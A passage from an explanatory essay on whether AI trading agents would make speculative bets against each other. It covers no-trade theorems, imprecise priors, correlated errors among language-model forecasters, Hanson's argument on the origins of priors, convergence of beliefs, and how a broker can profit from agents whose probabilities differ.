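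They proved that trade is rationalizable exactly when the signals form a cycle. A must gain from trading when it has one signal and B has another. When B has that signal, it must gain from trading if A has a certain further signal, and so on, until the chain returns to its start. A and B's bet at 55 cents is the shortest possible cycle, because both expect to gain in the same situation. They can therefore still bet however much each reasons about the other's rationality.

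Agents can still bet against each other even if they have a common prior. In Morris and Skiadas's card game, each of two players looks at a card from a shuffled deck and either walks away at no cost or puts $10 into a pot. If both put money in, player 1 wins the $20 when the cards have the same colour and player 2 wins it when they don't. When both have black cards, player 1 might stay in because he thinks player 2 will do so only with black, while player 2 stays in because she thinks player 1 will do so only with red. Each can justify that guess by a further guess about what the other is thinking, without end.

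A second game has no such cycle. Each player opens an envelope containing between $1 and $10 and can offer to swap it for the other's. A player with $10 won't offer. A player with $9 knows this and won't offer either, since a swap could only bring $9 or less, and the same reasoning applies to each lower amount down to $1. The card game has no best card, but here both players agree that $10 is best, so the reasoning can start there, as it started from the extreme signals in Milgrom and Stokey's five-signal bet.

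Common knowledge of rationality is therefore not enough to stop speculative bets, even with a common prior. In the card game, at least one player who stays in is wrong about when the other will stay in. To rule out the bet, the players must also predict each other's strategies correctly. Milgrom and Stokey avoid this problem by assuming that, when the trade happens, it is common knowledge that everyone finds it acceptable. Two AI agents that submit orders at the same time, without seeing each other's, are closer to the card players.

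### What the agents can verify

Private information can prevent a bet even between agents with different priors. If it is common knowledge that A always knows what a contract will pay, B should refuse every offer from A, whatever their priors. In *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, Galanis (2025) asks how much less A could know before B should consider accepting.

Galanis considers a security, an asset whose payment depends on the state of the world. He says there is common-knowledge trade if the agents' expected values for the security are common knowledge and differ. A security is threshold verifiable if, for some amount x, one agent would know in one state that the payment is below x and in another state that it is above x. Both states must be reachable by alternating between the agents' partitions. A security that pays the same amount in all reachable states is also threshold verifiable.

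Galanis proves that threshold verifiability rules out common-knowledge trade for every set of priors, and that without it some priors produce such trade. The first result holds because an agent that sometimes knows the payment is below x and sometimes knows it is above x must have different expected values in the two cases, so its expected value can't be common knowledge. For the second result, Galanis assumes that the security pays a different amount in every state. If no agent can separate high payments from low ones in this way, some priors keep each agent's expected value the same whatever it learns, while giving two agents different expected values.

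For example, a share in an oil well pays $0, $1, $2 or $3 in states 1 to 4. A is a geologist and B is an investor who learns nothing.

- A's test reveals whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}. A then values the share at no more than $1 or no less than $2, whatever A's prior. The share is threshold verifiable with x = $1.50, and there is no common-knowledge trade.
- A's test reveals only whether the state is in {1,4} or {2,3}. If A's prior makes the four states equally likely, A values the share at $1.50 after either result. If B's prior is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), B values it at $2. Both values are common knowledge, and A can sell to B for $1.75.

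The theorem offers less protection than it seems to, because common-knowledge trade is a strict notion. Galanis points out that Samet's definition of a bet requires only that everyone expects a gain, not that the exact expected values are common knowledge. Under that definition, A and B can bet even with the first test. Suppose A values the share at $0.50 after learning {1,2} and at $2.20 after learning {3,4}, while B starts out optimistic and values it at $2.50. At a price of $2.40, A wants to sell after either result, so B learns nothing from the offer and expects to gain 10 cents. Both expect a gain in every state, even though the share is threshold verifiable.

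A stronger condition is what Galanis calls maxmin verifiability, under which some agent would recognise the highest or the lowest possible payment if it were the true one, as an expert might recognise a dry well. According to Galanis, the market for catastrophe bonds depends on this condition not holding. These bonds pay a high yield, but investors lose their whole principal if a specified disaster, such as a hurricane, strikes. Investors buy them because everyone knows that no scientist can predict such a hurricane with certainty.

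Agents can bet even if their combined information would settle the question. In another of Galanis's examples, a security pays its holder $1 in states 1 and 4 and costs its holder $1 in states 2 and 3. A learns whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and B learns whether it is in {1,3} or {2,4}, so together they could identify the state. But A's prior makes states 2 and 3 twice as likely as 1 and 4, and B's does the reverse. Whatever they learn, A expects the security to lose 33 cents and B expects it to gain 33 cents, so B buys it from A. Sharing these estimates wouldn't stop the bet, because each agent's estimate is the same in every state and so reveals nothing about which state they are in. Sharing what they had learned would stop it. AI agents that exchange only forecasts or prices could likewise bet on a question that their combined data would settle.

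Conversation can even make a bet possible. Galanis adds a fifth state in which the security pays $5 and which A would recognise. This makes the security threshold verifiable, so at first there is no common-knowledge trade. But if the state is one of the original four, A announces a value other than $5, and B rules out the fifth state. They are then back in the four-state example and disagree forever.

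### Precise probabilities

An agent may assign a range of probabilities to a rate cut instead of a single figure. *Trade with Heterogeneous Multiple Priors* (Kajii and Ui, 2004) studies agents that hold a set of probability distributions and judge any trade by its lowest expected value over that set.

Suppose A puts the probability of a cut between 0.55 and 0.75, and B puts it between 0.35 and 0.60. A uses the low end of its range when buying, so it will buy only below 55 cents. B uses the high end of its range when selling and will sell only above 60 cents, so no price suits both. They would bet if they acted on the midpoints of their ranges, 0.65 and 0.475. They would also bet if B's range ended at 0.50, at any price between 50 and 55 cents.

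Kajii and Ui's theorem extends Samet's geometric result from the previous section. Each agent has a set made up of all the priors consistent with its possible sets of posteriors, plus every weighted average of those priors. There is a bet that everyone wants in every state exactly when no prior belongs to every agent's set.

Two agents can have no mutually attractive bet even if they have no prior in common. Suppose there are three states and no private information. The first agent considers the distributions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), and the second considers (0, 1, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2). Each agent's pair has (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) as a weighted average. Any bet that looked good to an agent under both of its distributions would also look good under this average, but a zero-sum bet can't look good to both agents under the same distribution.

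Whether caution prevents a bet also depends on how the agents update. Agents that start from the same set of distributions have no agreeable bet if they apply Bayes's rule to every distribution in the set, as long as each distribution gives every possible piece of evidence a positive probability. They may have an agreeable bet if they use maximum-likelihood updating, which applies Bayes's rule only to the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability.

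Kajii and Ui give an example in which two agents start with the same imprecise beliefs and follow the same updating rule, but end up wanting to bet. There are four states, and the agents' shared set of distributions contains (0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.4), (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0.2) and all mixtures of the two. A learns whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and B learns whether it is in {1,3} or {2,4}. Each agent then keeps only the distribution that gave its evidence the highest probability. If A learns {1,2}, it keeps the second distribution, which gave that evidence a probability of 0.8, and considers states 1 and 2 equally likely. If it learns {3,4}, it keeps the first and considers states 3 and 4 equally likely. Either way, A gives the event {1,4} a probability of exactly 1/2. B gives it exactly 1/3, whichever evidence it receives. Discarding distributions has left each agent with a precise probability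 for {1,4}, and they want to bet because those probabilities differ.

Cautious agents may also trade if they already hold risky positions. In another example from Kajii and Ui, A gives an event a probability of 0.4 and B's range for it is 0.25 to 1, so they wouldn't begin a bet on it. But suppose A has already bet $1 on the event, with B on the other side. A expects to lose 20 cents, and B's worst-case expected loss is the whole dollar. If they switch sides, A expects to gain 20 cents and B's worst-case expected loss falls to 50 cents, so both prefer to switch. Kajii and Ui don't consider this pure speculation, because the trade can reduce the uncertainty of the agents' existing positions.

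An AI agent that declines both sides of a bet may still have precise probabilities. In Morris's model (*Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, 1997), agents with precise probabilities set a lower price for buying a bet than for selling it, because the other side may know something they don't.

### Unlimited computation

Agents that stop reasoning too early may accept a bet they would otherwise refuse, as in Milgrom and Stokey's five-signal example. Galanis mentions a related point that John Geanakoplos made in 1989, that agents with a common prior can still trade if they process information incorrectly.

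Li and Deng (2025) conclude in *Will AI Trade?* that AI agents with equal computing power may trade, while agents with slightly unequal power reach a stable outcome without trade. Their agents have no private information and nothing to disagree about, so the result doesn't depend on different priors.

The model starts from an ordinary game in which two players each choose an action once. In the "unfolding" version, each player commits at the start to an infinite sequence of actions, and its payoff is the long-run average. The output of a machine with finite memory eventually repeats, so Li and Deng define an agent's rationality level as the length of the block it repeats. An agent at level 3 must use a block of exactly three actions. Li and Deng then let both players' levels grow without limit while the relative difference between them shrinks to zero.

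The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a stable outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Because the levels keep growing, the paper requires that the most either player could gain shrinks to zero. It proves that players can reach such an equilibrium in every finite two-player game exactly when their levels differ at every stage from some point on. If the levels are equal, there are some games in which the players can't reach one.

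Li and Deng illustrate this with Matching Pennies. Each player shows heads (H) or tails (T), and player 1 wins 1 if they match while player 2 wins 1 if they don't. Suppose that player 1 repeats HT and player 2 repeats HTT. The combined pattern takes six rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | H | T | H | T | H | T |
| Player 2 | H | T | T | H | T | T |
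| Winner | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Because 2 and 3 have no common factor, each action in player 1's block is paired with each action in player 2's block exactly once. For player 1, this is equivalent to facing an opponent who shows tails at random two-thirds of the time. Player 1 now wins half the rounds and could win at most two-thirds, by always showing tails, so its possible gain is 1/6. With longer blocks, the players can get closer to an even mix of heads and tails, and the possible gain shrinks towards zero.

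When the players' blocks are the same length, each action always meets the same opposing action. One player must be winning at most half the rounds, and it could gain at least 1/2 by switching to a block that wins every round, however long the blocks are. If agents can also choose blocks shorter than their maximum, unequal power no longer helps in this game. The player with the longer block can switch to the other's length and win every round, and Li and Deng show that one of the players can always gain at least 1/3.

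The mathematics doesn't support the word "trade", however. Li and Deng interpret a Nash equilibrium as no trade, and a failure to reach one as trade in the form of "persistent strategic adjustments". Their model has no price and no asset that changes hands, and neither player can decline to play, whereas the no-trade theorem is about offers that agents can refuse. Players also win and lose rounds whether or not they reach an equilibrium. Ordinary trade often happens in equilibrium, too. If a shop and a customer are both content with the price of a pair of shoes, neither has a reason to change strategy, and the customer still buys the shoes.

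The players in the model also don't adjust over time. Both fix their sequences at the start, and the theorem shows only that one of them would have preferred another sequence. The result depends on the players being predictable. If each chose heads or tails using random numbers that the other couldn't predict, neither could gain by changing its strategy, even with equal computing power.

For these reasons, Li and Deng's warning that slightly unequal AI agents could cause a "silence of the market" doesn't follow from their theorem. But their example shows that an agent that repeats a fixed pattern can lose every round to an opponent that knows the pattern and can match its length, even if the two agree on every probability.

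## Do AI systems have different priors, and would they keep them?

The theorems assume agents that already have priors. Nobody writes a prior into a language model, so it isn't obvious what "prior" means in that case, or whether two models' priors differ enough to make them bet.

### What counts as a model's prior

A language model uses its input to calculate a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its weights, the numbers that determine this calculation, are set in training and usually stay fixed while the model is in use. If a user asks whether the Federal Reserve will cut rates, the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no" can serve as the model's probabilities that it will or won't. The model's prior is then the probability it assigns before anyone adds news, data or search results to the question.

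A model's beliefs at the end of training are a prior only relative to the information that comes later. They already reflect an enormous amount of text, so they could equally be called a posterior. Suppose model A trained on more central-bank minutes than model B. The two have different priors if we start from the end of training, but if we start from before training, they may have a common prior and different private information. In that case, each should take the other's offer to bet as a sign of what the other has read, and the no-trade theorem gives them a reason to refuse.

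In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) treat a model's state at the end of training as its prior. They designed a system in which language models bet on their own predictions, and they describe two extreme cases. Copies of one model that receive the same question with different additional text resemble agents with a common prior and private information. Different models that receive only the same question resemble agents with different priors, because their disagreement must come from their architecture, training data or fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues note that both sources of disagreement often appear together in practice.

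In one of their experiments, which illustrates the first case, between 4 and 12 copies of Aloe, a medical model, answer a question about biomedical research, and one copy chosen at random also receives the abstract of a relevant study. The other copies have good reason to defer to the one with the abstract, but recognising it is harder, because extra information can make an agent less sure. Luo and colleagues built a set of forecasting questions, BayesX, in which the private text often moves a confident model towards giving each answer equal probability. In those cases, an agent that took confidence as a sign of information would defer to the wrong copy.

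### Where the comparison breaks down

Luo and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the model's calculation. An agent in a trading app usually writes text instead, choosing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Two copies with the same weights and the same input can therefore give different answers, even though they have nothing to bet on according to the theory.

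In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. In their main experiment, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, traded on questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. In each of three rounds, the agents took turns seeing the market price, naming an answer and stating their confidence. An agent bet only if its confidence exceeded the price, and bet more when the gap was larger. Each agent started with $100 and kept any winnings for the next question, up to 50 questions.

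For each pair of agents, Begin and colleagues calculated the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 1 means both agents are wrong on exactly the same questions, and 0 means knowing one agent's errors doesn't help predict the other's. The average correlation was 0.70 in the market and 0.59 when copies of Llama answered alone, without seeing any prices.

If questions have two possible answers, each agent is wrong on a share q of them, and the correlation between the agents' errors is r, then they give opposite answers on a share 2q(1 − q)(1 − r). Llama was wrong about 30% of the time, so two copies answering alone would contradict each other on roughly 17% of the questions. The agents also stated confidences between 0.9 and 1.0 whether or not they were right. Two copies that each give 0.9 to opposite answers would bet at 50 cents, each expecting to gain 40 cents. They would bet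 because each copy treats one random draw as its considered belief, not because they have different priors or private information. Asking each copy the question many times and averaging the answers would remove most of this betting.

The correlation between copies fell as the temperature rose. It was 0.85 at a temperature of 0.3, 0.54 at 1.0 and 0.21 at 1.5, but at 1.5 the agents were also noticeably less accurate.

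When Begin and colleagues gave the ten copies roles such as sceptic, Bayesian or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear change in accuracy. A role contains no evidence about the question, so it shouldn't affect an agent that already has a prior and updates correctly. One way to keep the theory is to treat the model and its standing instructions together as the agent. Two copies with different roles then have different priors, and a principal can change an agent's prior by rewriting a sentence in its instructions.

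A model may also have no prior in the strict sense. It answers each question separately, and nothing forces its answers to be consistent. Suppose it gives 0.6 to "the Fed will cut rates" and 0.5 to "the Fed will not cut rates". No probability distribution produces both numbers, so whether this agent agrees with another depends on the contract's wording.

A workable definition of an AI agent's prior is the average probability it gives across many sampled answers, under its standing instructions, before it sees the information at issue. Even this definition works only to the extent that the agent's answers are consistent.

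### How far apart the models are

Begin and colleagues also compared four families of small models: Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM. The average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. If every model were wrong 30% of the time, as Llama was, different models would disagree on about 25% of the questions, against 13% for copies. Some of that 25% is random noise, so lasting differences in the models' beliefs account for less than 25%.

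They express the result as an effective number of independent forecasters, N / (1 + (N − 1)r), for N agents with an average correlation of r. Ten copies of Llama in the market are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten agents with the correlation found between different models would be worth 2.2. The formula never exceeds 1/r, so adding copies hardly helps. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were all about as accurate as a single agent.

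Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training in which developers show a model pairs of responses and adjust its weights to favour the preferred one. They tested models from before and after training with one form of it, direct preference optimisation. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller of two Tulu 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger, which has 70 billion weights. It rose from 0.18 to 0.64 for a third pair of models, but the earlier model in that pair was barely better than chance, and answers close to random guesses can't correlate much.

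However, these before-and-after figures compare copies of the same model. They show that preference optimisation makes a model's answers more consistent, as a lower temperature would, but not that it brings one company's model closer to another's. The 0.40 between families is the relevant figure for that question, but Begin and colleagues didn't report how it changes with training. They also acknowledge that the questions, which were chosen to expose common misconceptions, may make models look more alike than they are on other subjects.

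Forecasts of real events seem to show even more similarity. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise". Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier work that Spiro cites.

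The 0.77 is weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. All the models' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, and that alone makes them correlate. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters pick probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of each other and of the facts. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to each error, and the forecaster's own choices add 0.04. The correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86.

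Two models could bet against each other even if their errors were perfectly correlated. If one model's probability were always 10 points above the other's, the correlation would be 1, and they would have a bet to make on every question. In Spiro's data, all three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", Claude by 7 points on average and Gemini by 14, so the forecasts of those two must differ by at least 7 points on average. On a contract priced near 50 cents, a 7-point gap means that the gains the two traders expect add up to 7 cents, and under the Kalshi formula quoted earlier they would pay about 3.5 cents in fees between them. These models are now well behind the best available, and the forecasts of newer models may be closer together or further apart.

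The lean towards "yes" could also make a model's probabilities inconsistent. If it affected a question and its reverse equally, the model's two probabilities of "yes" would add up to more than 1.

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem with outcomes, because two models that are both wrong can still choose different wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In one set of tests, a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though no public information links the two. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

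The models in the Colombian test also still disagreed. The best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 8% of the questions the best model was wrong and another was right. A majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, so voting didn't identify which model to trust, and a bet between two of them would face the same difficulty.

Models also differ in how often they guess when they could decline to answer, but this is only indirect evidence about priors. Suppose two models each give their best answer a probability of 0.4. If one answers whenever that probability is above 0.3 and the other only when it is above 0.6, the first guesses and the second declines, although they hold the same belief. The difference comes from what training rewarded. Two models that guess equally often may also have quite different beliefs. Comparing priors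 requires asking both models for probabilities on the same questions many times.

### Hanson's argument about the origins of priors

Even if two AI agents have different priors, they may have reason to give them up. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) argues that agents who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior.

In the standard theory, every agent knows everyone's prior in every state, so it can't assign probabilities to how those priors arose. Hanson adds an imaginary earlier stage, at which the agent doesn't yet know which prior it will receive. Its beliefs at that stage, called its pre-prior, cover both ordinary events and who gets which prior. Hanson then proposes a condition called pre-rationality, which requires that if we condition A's pre-prior on A having received prior p and B having received prior q, the result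 is p.

Suppose a developer flips a fair coin. On heads, A gets a prior of 0.7 for a rate cut and B gets 0.4, and on tails the numbers are swapped. The coin lands heads. Pre-rationality requires A's pre-prior to give a cut a probability of 0.7 after heads and 0.4 after tails. But if A thinks the coin has nothing to do with the Federal Reserve, the two probabilities must be equal. To keep its prior, A has to believe that the coin and the Fed are connected. Bayes's rule gives the connection that each agent must believe in:

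| | Chance of heads if the Fed will cut | Chance of heads if it won't |
|---|---|---|
| What A must believe | 64% | 33% |
| What B must believe | 36% | 67% |
| A fair, unconnected coin | 50% | 50% |

To keep different priors, A and B must disagree about the coin, and neither can accept the ordinary account of it. Hanson calls this an origin dispute. He also proves that once A knows its own prior, it must believe that B's prior provides no further information about any event. A must believe that its own prior tracks the truth and that B's does so only where it happens to match A's.

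Hanson was writing about people. If genes make one sister more optimistic than another, the usual rules of inheritance give neither sister a reason to think she got her gene because optimism was warranted. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he compares this to learning that someone stuck a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior, a change you would probably want to reverse.

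The argument is more concrete for AI systems than for people, because a developer can record the data, the random starting values and each stage of tuning that shaped an agent's first beliefs, and can show the agent the record. People can only guess at how their genes and upbringing shaped theirs. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, a short explanation on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI that knows its drunk programmer set its optimism, on a scale from −100 to +100, by mashing the number keys. Pairs of models like those that Begin and colleagues tested come close to a real version of this example, because comparing them shows which stage of training produced a difference.

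Most real differences between models aren't pure accidents, though. If one model read more about central banks, Hanson would classify that as different information, which the ordinary no-trade argument already covers. If a developer trained one model on the accuracy of its forecasts and another on how well people liked its answers, both agents might accept that the first model's prior is more accurate. The second agent then can't be pre-rational with the prior it has, and should move towards the first. The agents have an origin dispute only if each believes that its own training produced the more accurate prior, and a record of past forecasts would be good evidence about which is right.

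### Objections from Wei Dai and Abram Demski

The researcher Wei Dai describes a programmer who flips a coin to decide whether a robot will give a later, unrelated coin toss a 0.6 or a 0.4 probability of landing heads. The robot can keep the belief it was given without violating any law of probability. It isn't pre-rational, but pre-rationality doesn't determine what it should believe instead. In *Reflections on Prerationality*, Dai complains that Hanson defines the ideal without explaining how an agent that falls short could reach it.

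Dai also objects that an agent's values, like its prior, have an origin, which is often accidental. If the agent must treat its prior as information about its creation, it should have to treat its values the same way. All agents would then be under pressure to want the same things, which Dai considers absurd. Hanson replied that beliefs are about the world and values are about the agent, so it is reasonable for values, but not beliefs, to change when only the agent changes.

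Beliefs are hard to distinguish from values by observing behaviour, as Hanson accepts, because many combinations of the two lead to the same choices. An agent that gives a rate cut a probability of 0.5, but whose principal needs a dollar 7/3 times as badly if the cut happens, will pay up to 70 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does. An agent that gives the cut a probability of 0.7 and values every dollar equally will pay the same amount, but only this second agent has a reason to reconsider under Hanson's argument.

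Dai suggests one way out for the robot. It can reason that the version of itself that would have existed if the coin had landed the other way is in a mirror-image position. If it moved to 0.5, so would the other version, and 0.5 is the only number at which the two are treated alike. This argument depends on the symmetry between the two versions, which two models from competing companies lack.

The researcher Abram Demski reviews the debate in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. He shares Hanson's intuition but doesn't know how to make it work. He thinks something is wrong with the robot's position even though it breaks no rule. He compares the robot to one whose beliefs are occasionally altered by cosmic rays. A sensible designer would let that robot repair itself when it finds evidence of a hit. But Demski doubts that a condition on pre-priors can bind an agent that has no pre-prior.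 He also asks what an agent should do, in general, after learning how it was made. Hanson answered that he was adding one more constraint on rationality, and that a complete method for becoming rational is too much to ask. Demski partly accepts this, but says that if people keep failing to find a method, that would eventually count against the constraint.

In the discussion below Demski's post, a commenter imagined people who each roll a die at birth and set their prior for some claim to a tenth of the result, and asked whether they would be better off with the average, 0.35. Another participant replied that averaging reduces the expected squared error, because it removes the random variation and leaves the bias unchanged. With a die, the reduction is the variance of the roll divided by 100, or about 0.03. This is small compared with the squared error of 0.25 from always saying 0.5, but averaging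 doesn't reduce accuracy elsewhere.

A developer can train several models from different random starting values and average their forecasts. Hanson's argument is more persuasive as advice to that developer than as a prediction about agents already in use. An agent that reads its own training record may revise its probabilities or ignore the record, depending on how it was trained.

### Whether shared data removes disagreement

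Agents that reject Hanson's argument could still come to agree by watching the same events. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two agents agree on which events are impossible and keep observing the same events, their probabilities for all future events will almost certainly converge.

For example, suppose a central bank is either dovish, cutting rates at 70% of its meetings, or hawkish, cutting at 30%. Agent A gives "dovish" a probability of 0.7 and agent B gives it 0.4. Their probabilities for a cut at the next meeting are 0.58 and 0.46, a gap worth 12 cents on a $1 contract. Each cut multiplies the odds of "dovish" by 7/3, and each meeting without a cut divides them by the same factor. After 14 cuts in 20 meetings, both agents' odds have grown by a factor of almost 900. A's odds are still three and a half times B's, but both agents are nearly certain that the bank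 is dovish, and the gap on the next contract is about a twentieth of a cent. At eight meetings a year, 20 meetings take two and a half years.

The agents in this example agree about what each type of bank would do. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that the result can fail if agents are unsure how to interpret the evidence. Even when this uncertainty is vanishingly small, they can still disagree substantially after infinitely many observations.

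To see how, let A and B both start at 0.5 for "dovish" and judge the bank by whether its speeches are soft or stern. Both expect a dovish bank to give soft speeches 70% of the time and a hawkish bank 30%. But each allows a small chance that the split will be even:

| Long-run share of soft speeches | A, if the bank is dovish | A, if it is hawkish | B, if the bank is dovish | B, if it is hawkish |
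|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99% | 0 | 99.9% | 0 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 30% | 0 | 99.9% | 0 | 99% |

Suppose that after thousands of speeches, half have been soft. Both agents can rule out 70% and 30%. A thinks an even split is ten times as likely from a dovish bank as from a hawkish one, so A's probability that the bank is dovish rises to 0.91. B thinks it is ten times as likely from a hawkish bank, so B's probability falls to 0.09. They began in agreement and saw the same evidence, but now disagree sharply. Dividing all the small chances by a thousand would not change these results, because only their ratio matters. In this example, both agents would have considered such a record very unlikely in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues work out more generally when a small amount of uncertainty leads to significant disagreement. An earlier version of their paper, *Learning and Disagreement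 in an Uncertain World* (2006), applies the model to asset trading.

Agents have only finite data. *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians* (Liang, 2020) analyzes when a limited public record leaves room for speculative trade. A seller owns a good worth either 0 or 1 and can pay a fee to offer it to a buyer at a fixed price. With a common prior, the seller would never pay. In Liang's version, the buyer and seller both study the same past goods, whose values and several attributes are known. They know that a good is worth 1 exactly when each attribute falls within a certain range, but they don't know the ranges and may have different priors about them.

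The chance that the record leaves room for trade falls to zero as the number of past goods grows, and rises towards one as the number of attributes grows. In Liang's main example, with 10 attributes and 20 past goods, there is a 99% chance that the record allows some pair of reasonable beliefs under which the seller would pay the fee, though trade itself need not happen that often. Many sets of ranges fit so few past goods, and they can imply opposite values for the seller's good. Elections and interest-rate decisions resemble this case, because each has many features and few close precedents.

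AI agents also keep their priors because a model with fixed weights, unlike a person, doesn't remember earlier conversations. Even after watching 20 meetings, A and B return to 0.7 and 0.4 in each new conversation unless someone supplies the record again or the developer retrains the model.

### The cost of reaching agreement by talking

Two agents may also hold private information, which they need to exchange before they can agree. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication this takes when the agents lack a common prior. The paper is about people and AI systems agreeing on objectives, but its mathematics applies to any agents that must bring their expectations close together.

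N agents must come within ε of one another on all M questions, with a probability of failure of at most δ. Each question has up to D possible states. Nayebi measures the distance ν between two priors by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities. For priors of 0.7 and 0.4 on a yes-or-no event, ν is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages grows in proportion to

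MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term is the communication needed to reach a common prior. The agents announce their expectations in turn, as in Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's dialogues, until their remaining beliefs fit some common prior, even if their original beliefs didn't. They then adopt that prior. The second term is the communication needed to agree once they share a prior, which Nayebi takes from Aaronson's earlier work. The main problem is the number of states. A question that depends on 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, so the first term alone is in the billions for two agents.

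The proof has a gap that matters for betting. It assumes that as long as the agents disagree, some announcement will surprise a listener and let the listener rule out a state. A and B, who start from 0.7 and 0.4 with no private information, are a counterexample. Their announcements are the same in every state, so they rule out nothing, and no common prior ever fits. Galanis's security that pays or costs $1 is another counterexample, because both agents have evidence but their estimates never reveal it. The upper bound therefore doesn't guarantee that talking will end a disagreement between agents with different priors.

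Nayebi also proves lower bounds on the communication required in the hardest cases. The most general bound is proportional to MN² log(1/ε). It doesn't contain ν, the distance between priors, so it doesn't measure any extra communication caused by different priors. The distance appears only under further assumptions. If each bit of a message can shift the listeners' odds by only a limited factor, and the agents first build a common prior in a particular way, the bound becomes proportional to MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)). Doubling the distance between priors can then as much as double the required communication, and the distance term also grows in proportion to D, the number of states.

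For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi's bound on the time needed to agree is exponential in the number of states. A common prior removes that part of the bound, but the rest is still impractically large. In Nayebi's example, two agents share a prior and need only come within 0.5 of each other half the time, while looking roughly like perfect Bayesians to an outside observer. The bound on the number of steps still exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. This is an upper bound for one procedure, in which the agents simulate each other's possible evidence. Two language models could instead exchange the documents they have read, which would share their private information in one step and leave whatever disagreement their priors produce.

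## When does one agent exploit another?

Two agents that have read the same documents can still disagree because their priors differ. If they bet, each will think it is exploiting the other. When A buys the rate-cut contract from B at 55 cents, A calculates that B loses 15 cents on average, and B calculates that A does. Each calculation is correct given the probability it uses, so the disagreement alone doesn't show who is right. The next interest-rate decision won't provide much evidence either, because A's probability of a cut is only 1.75 times B's, and B can reasonably attribute one loss to bad luck.

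Over many bets, one agent's losses may become too large to explain this way. But a third party can profit from the disagreement immediately.

### A broker's sure profit

In an earlier example, a third agent traded with both A and B and gained 20 cents on the contract whatever happened. If A and B don't know about each other, such an agent can take almost all of the 30-cent gap between their probabilities by buying from B at 41 cents and selling to A at 69.

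| | If the cut happens | If it doesn't | Expected gain, by the agent's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, who buys at $0.69 | +$0.31 | −$0.69 | +$0.01 |
| B, who sells at $0.41 | −$0.59 | +$0.41 | +$0.01 |
| A and B together | −$0.28 | −$0.28 | +$0.02 |
| The broker | +$0.28 | +$0.28 | +$0.28 |

The pair is certain to lose 28 cents, although each agent is coherent, meaning that no set of bets it would accept guarantees a loss. A would buy at 69 cents but never sell at 41, and B would sell at 41 but never buy at 69. Together they make both trades, which no single probability could justify.

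Fees narrow the broker's margin slightly. At these prices, A and B each expect to gain $1.00 on 100 contracts, but under the Kalshi formula quoted earlier each would pay more than that in fees. At 42 and 68 cents both would accept, and the broker would keep about $22.76 after its own fees. The broker also has to complete both trades, because with only one it holds an ordinary bet.

The same thing can happen to agents with private information. Hellman and Pintér proved that agents have no common prior exactly when an uninformed outsider, whatever its own beliefs, can offer them trades that it expects to profit from and none of them expects to lose by. In finite models, the outsider can even be certain to profit. In the earlier four-state bet, A expected to gain 50 cents and B at least 25 cents, whatever they learned. An outsider that arranged the bet could charge A 49 cents and B 24 cents,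 and keep 73 cents in every state. An outsider can't guarantee itself a profit this way if the agents have a common prior. If it disagrees with their prior, it may still expect to win money from them, but it could be wrong.

A single agent can also be certain to lose money if its beliefs are inconsistent over time. Suppose an agent gives a cut a probability of 0.7 before reading a report, and will give it 0.5 afterwards whatever the report contains. A broker can sell it the contract at 69 cents, wait, and buy it back at 51. Hellman and Pintér showed that an agent is open to this kind of money pump exactly when its prior isn't a weighted average of its possible posteriors. A language model whose answers vary at random could lose money the same way, by buying at 69 cents in one session and selling at 41 in the next. So a broker's steady profit doesn't prove that its customers have different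 priors.

### Does the pair's loss argue for a common prior?

A standard argument for having consistent probabilities is that an agent without them can lose money for certain. This argument is about a single agent, so it does not by itself show that A and B ought to have a common prior.

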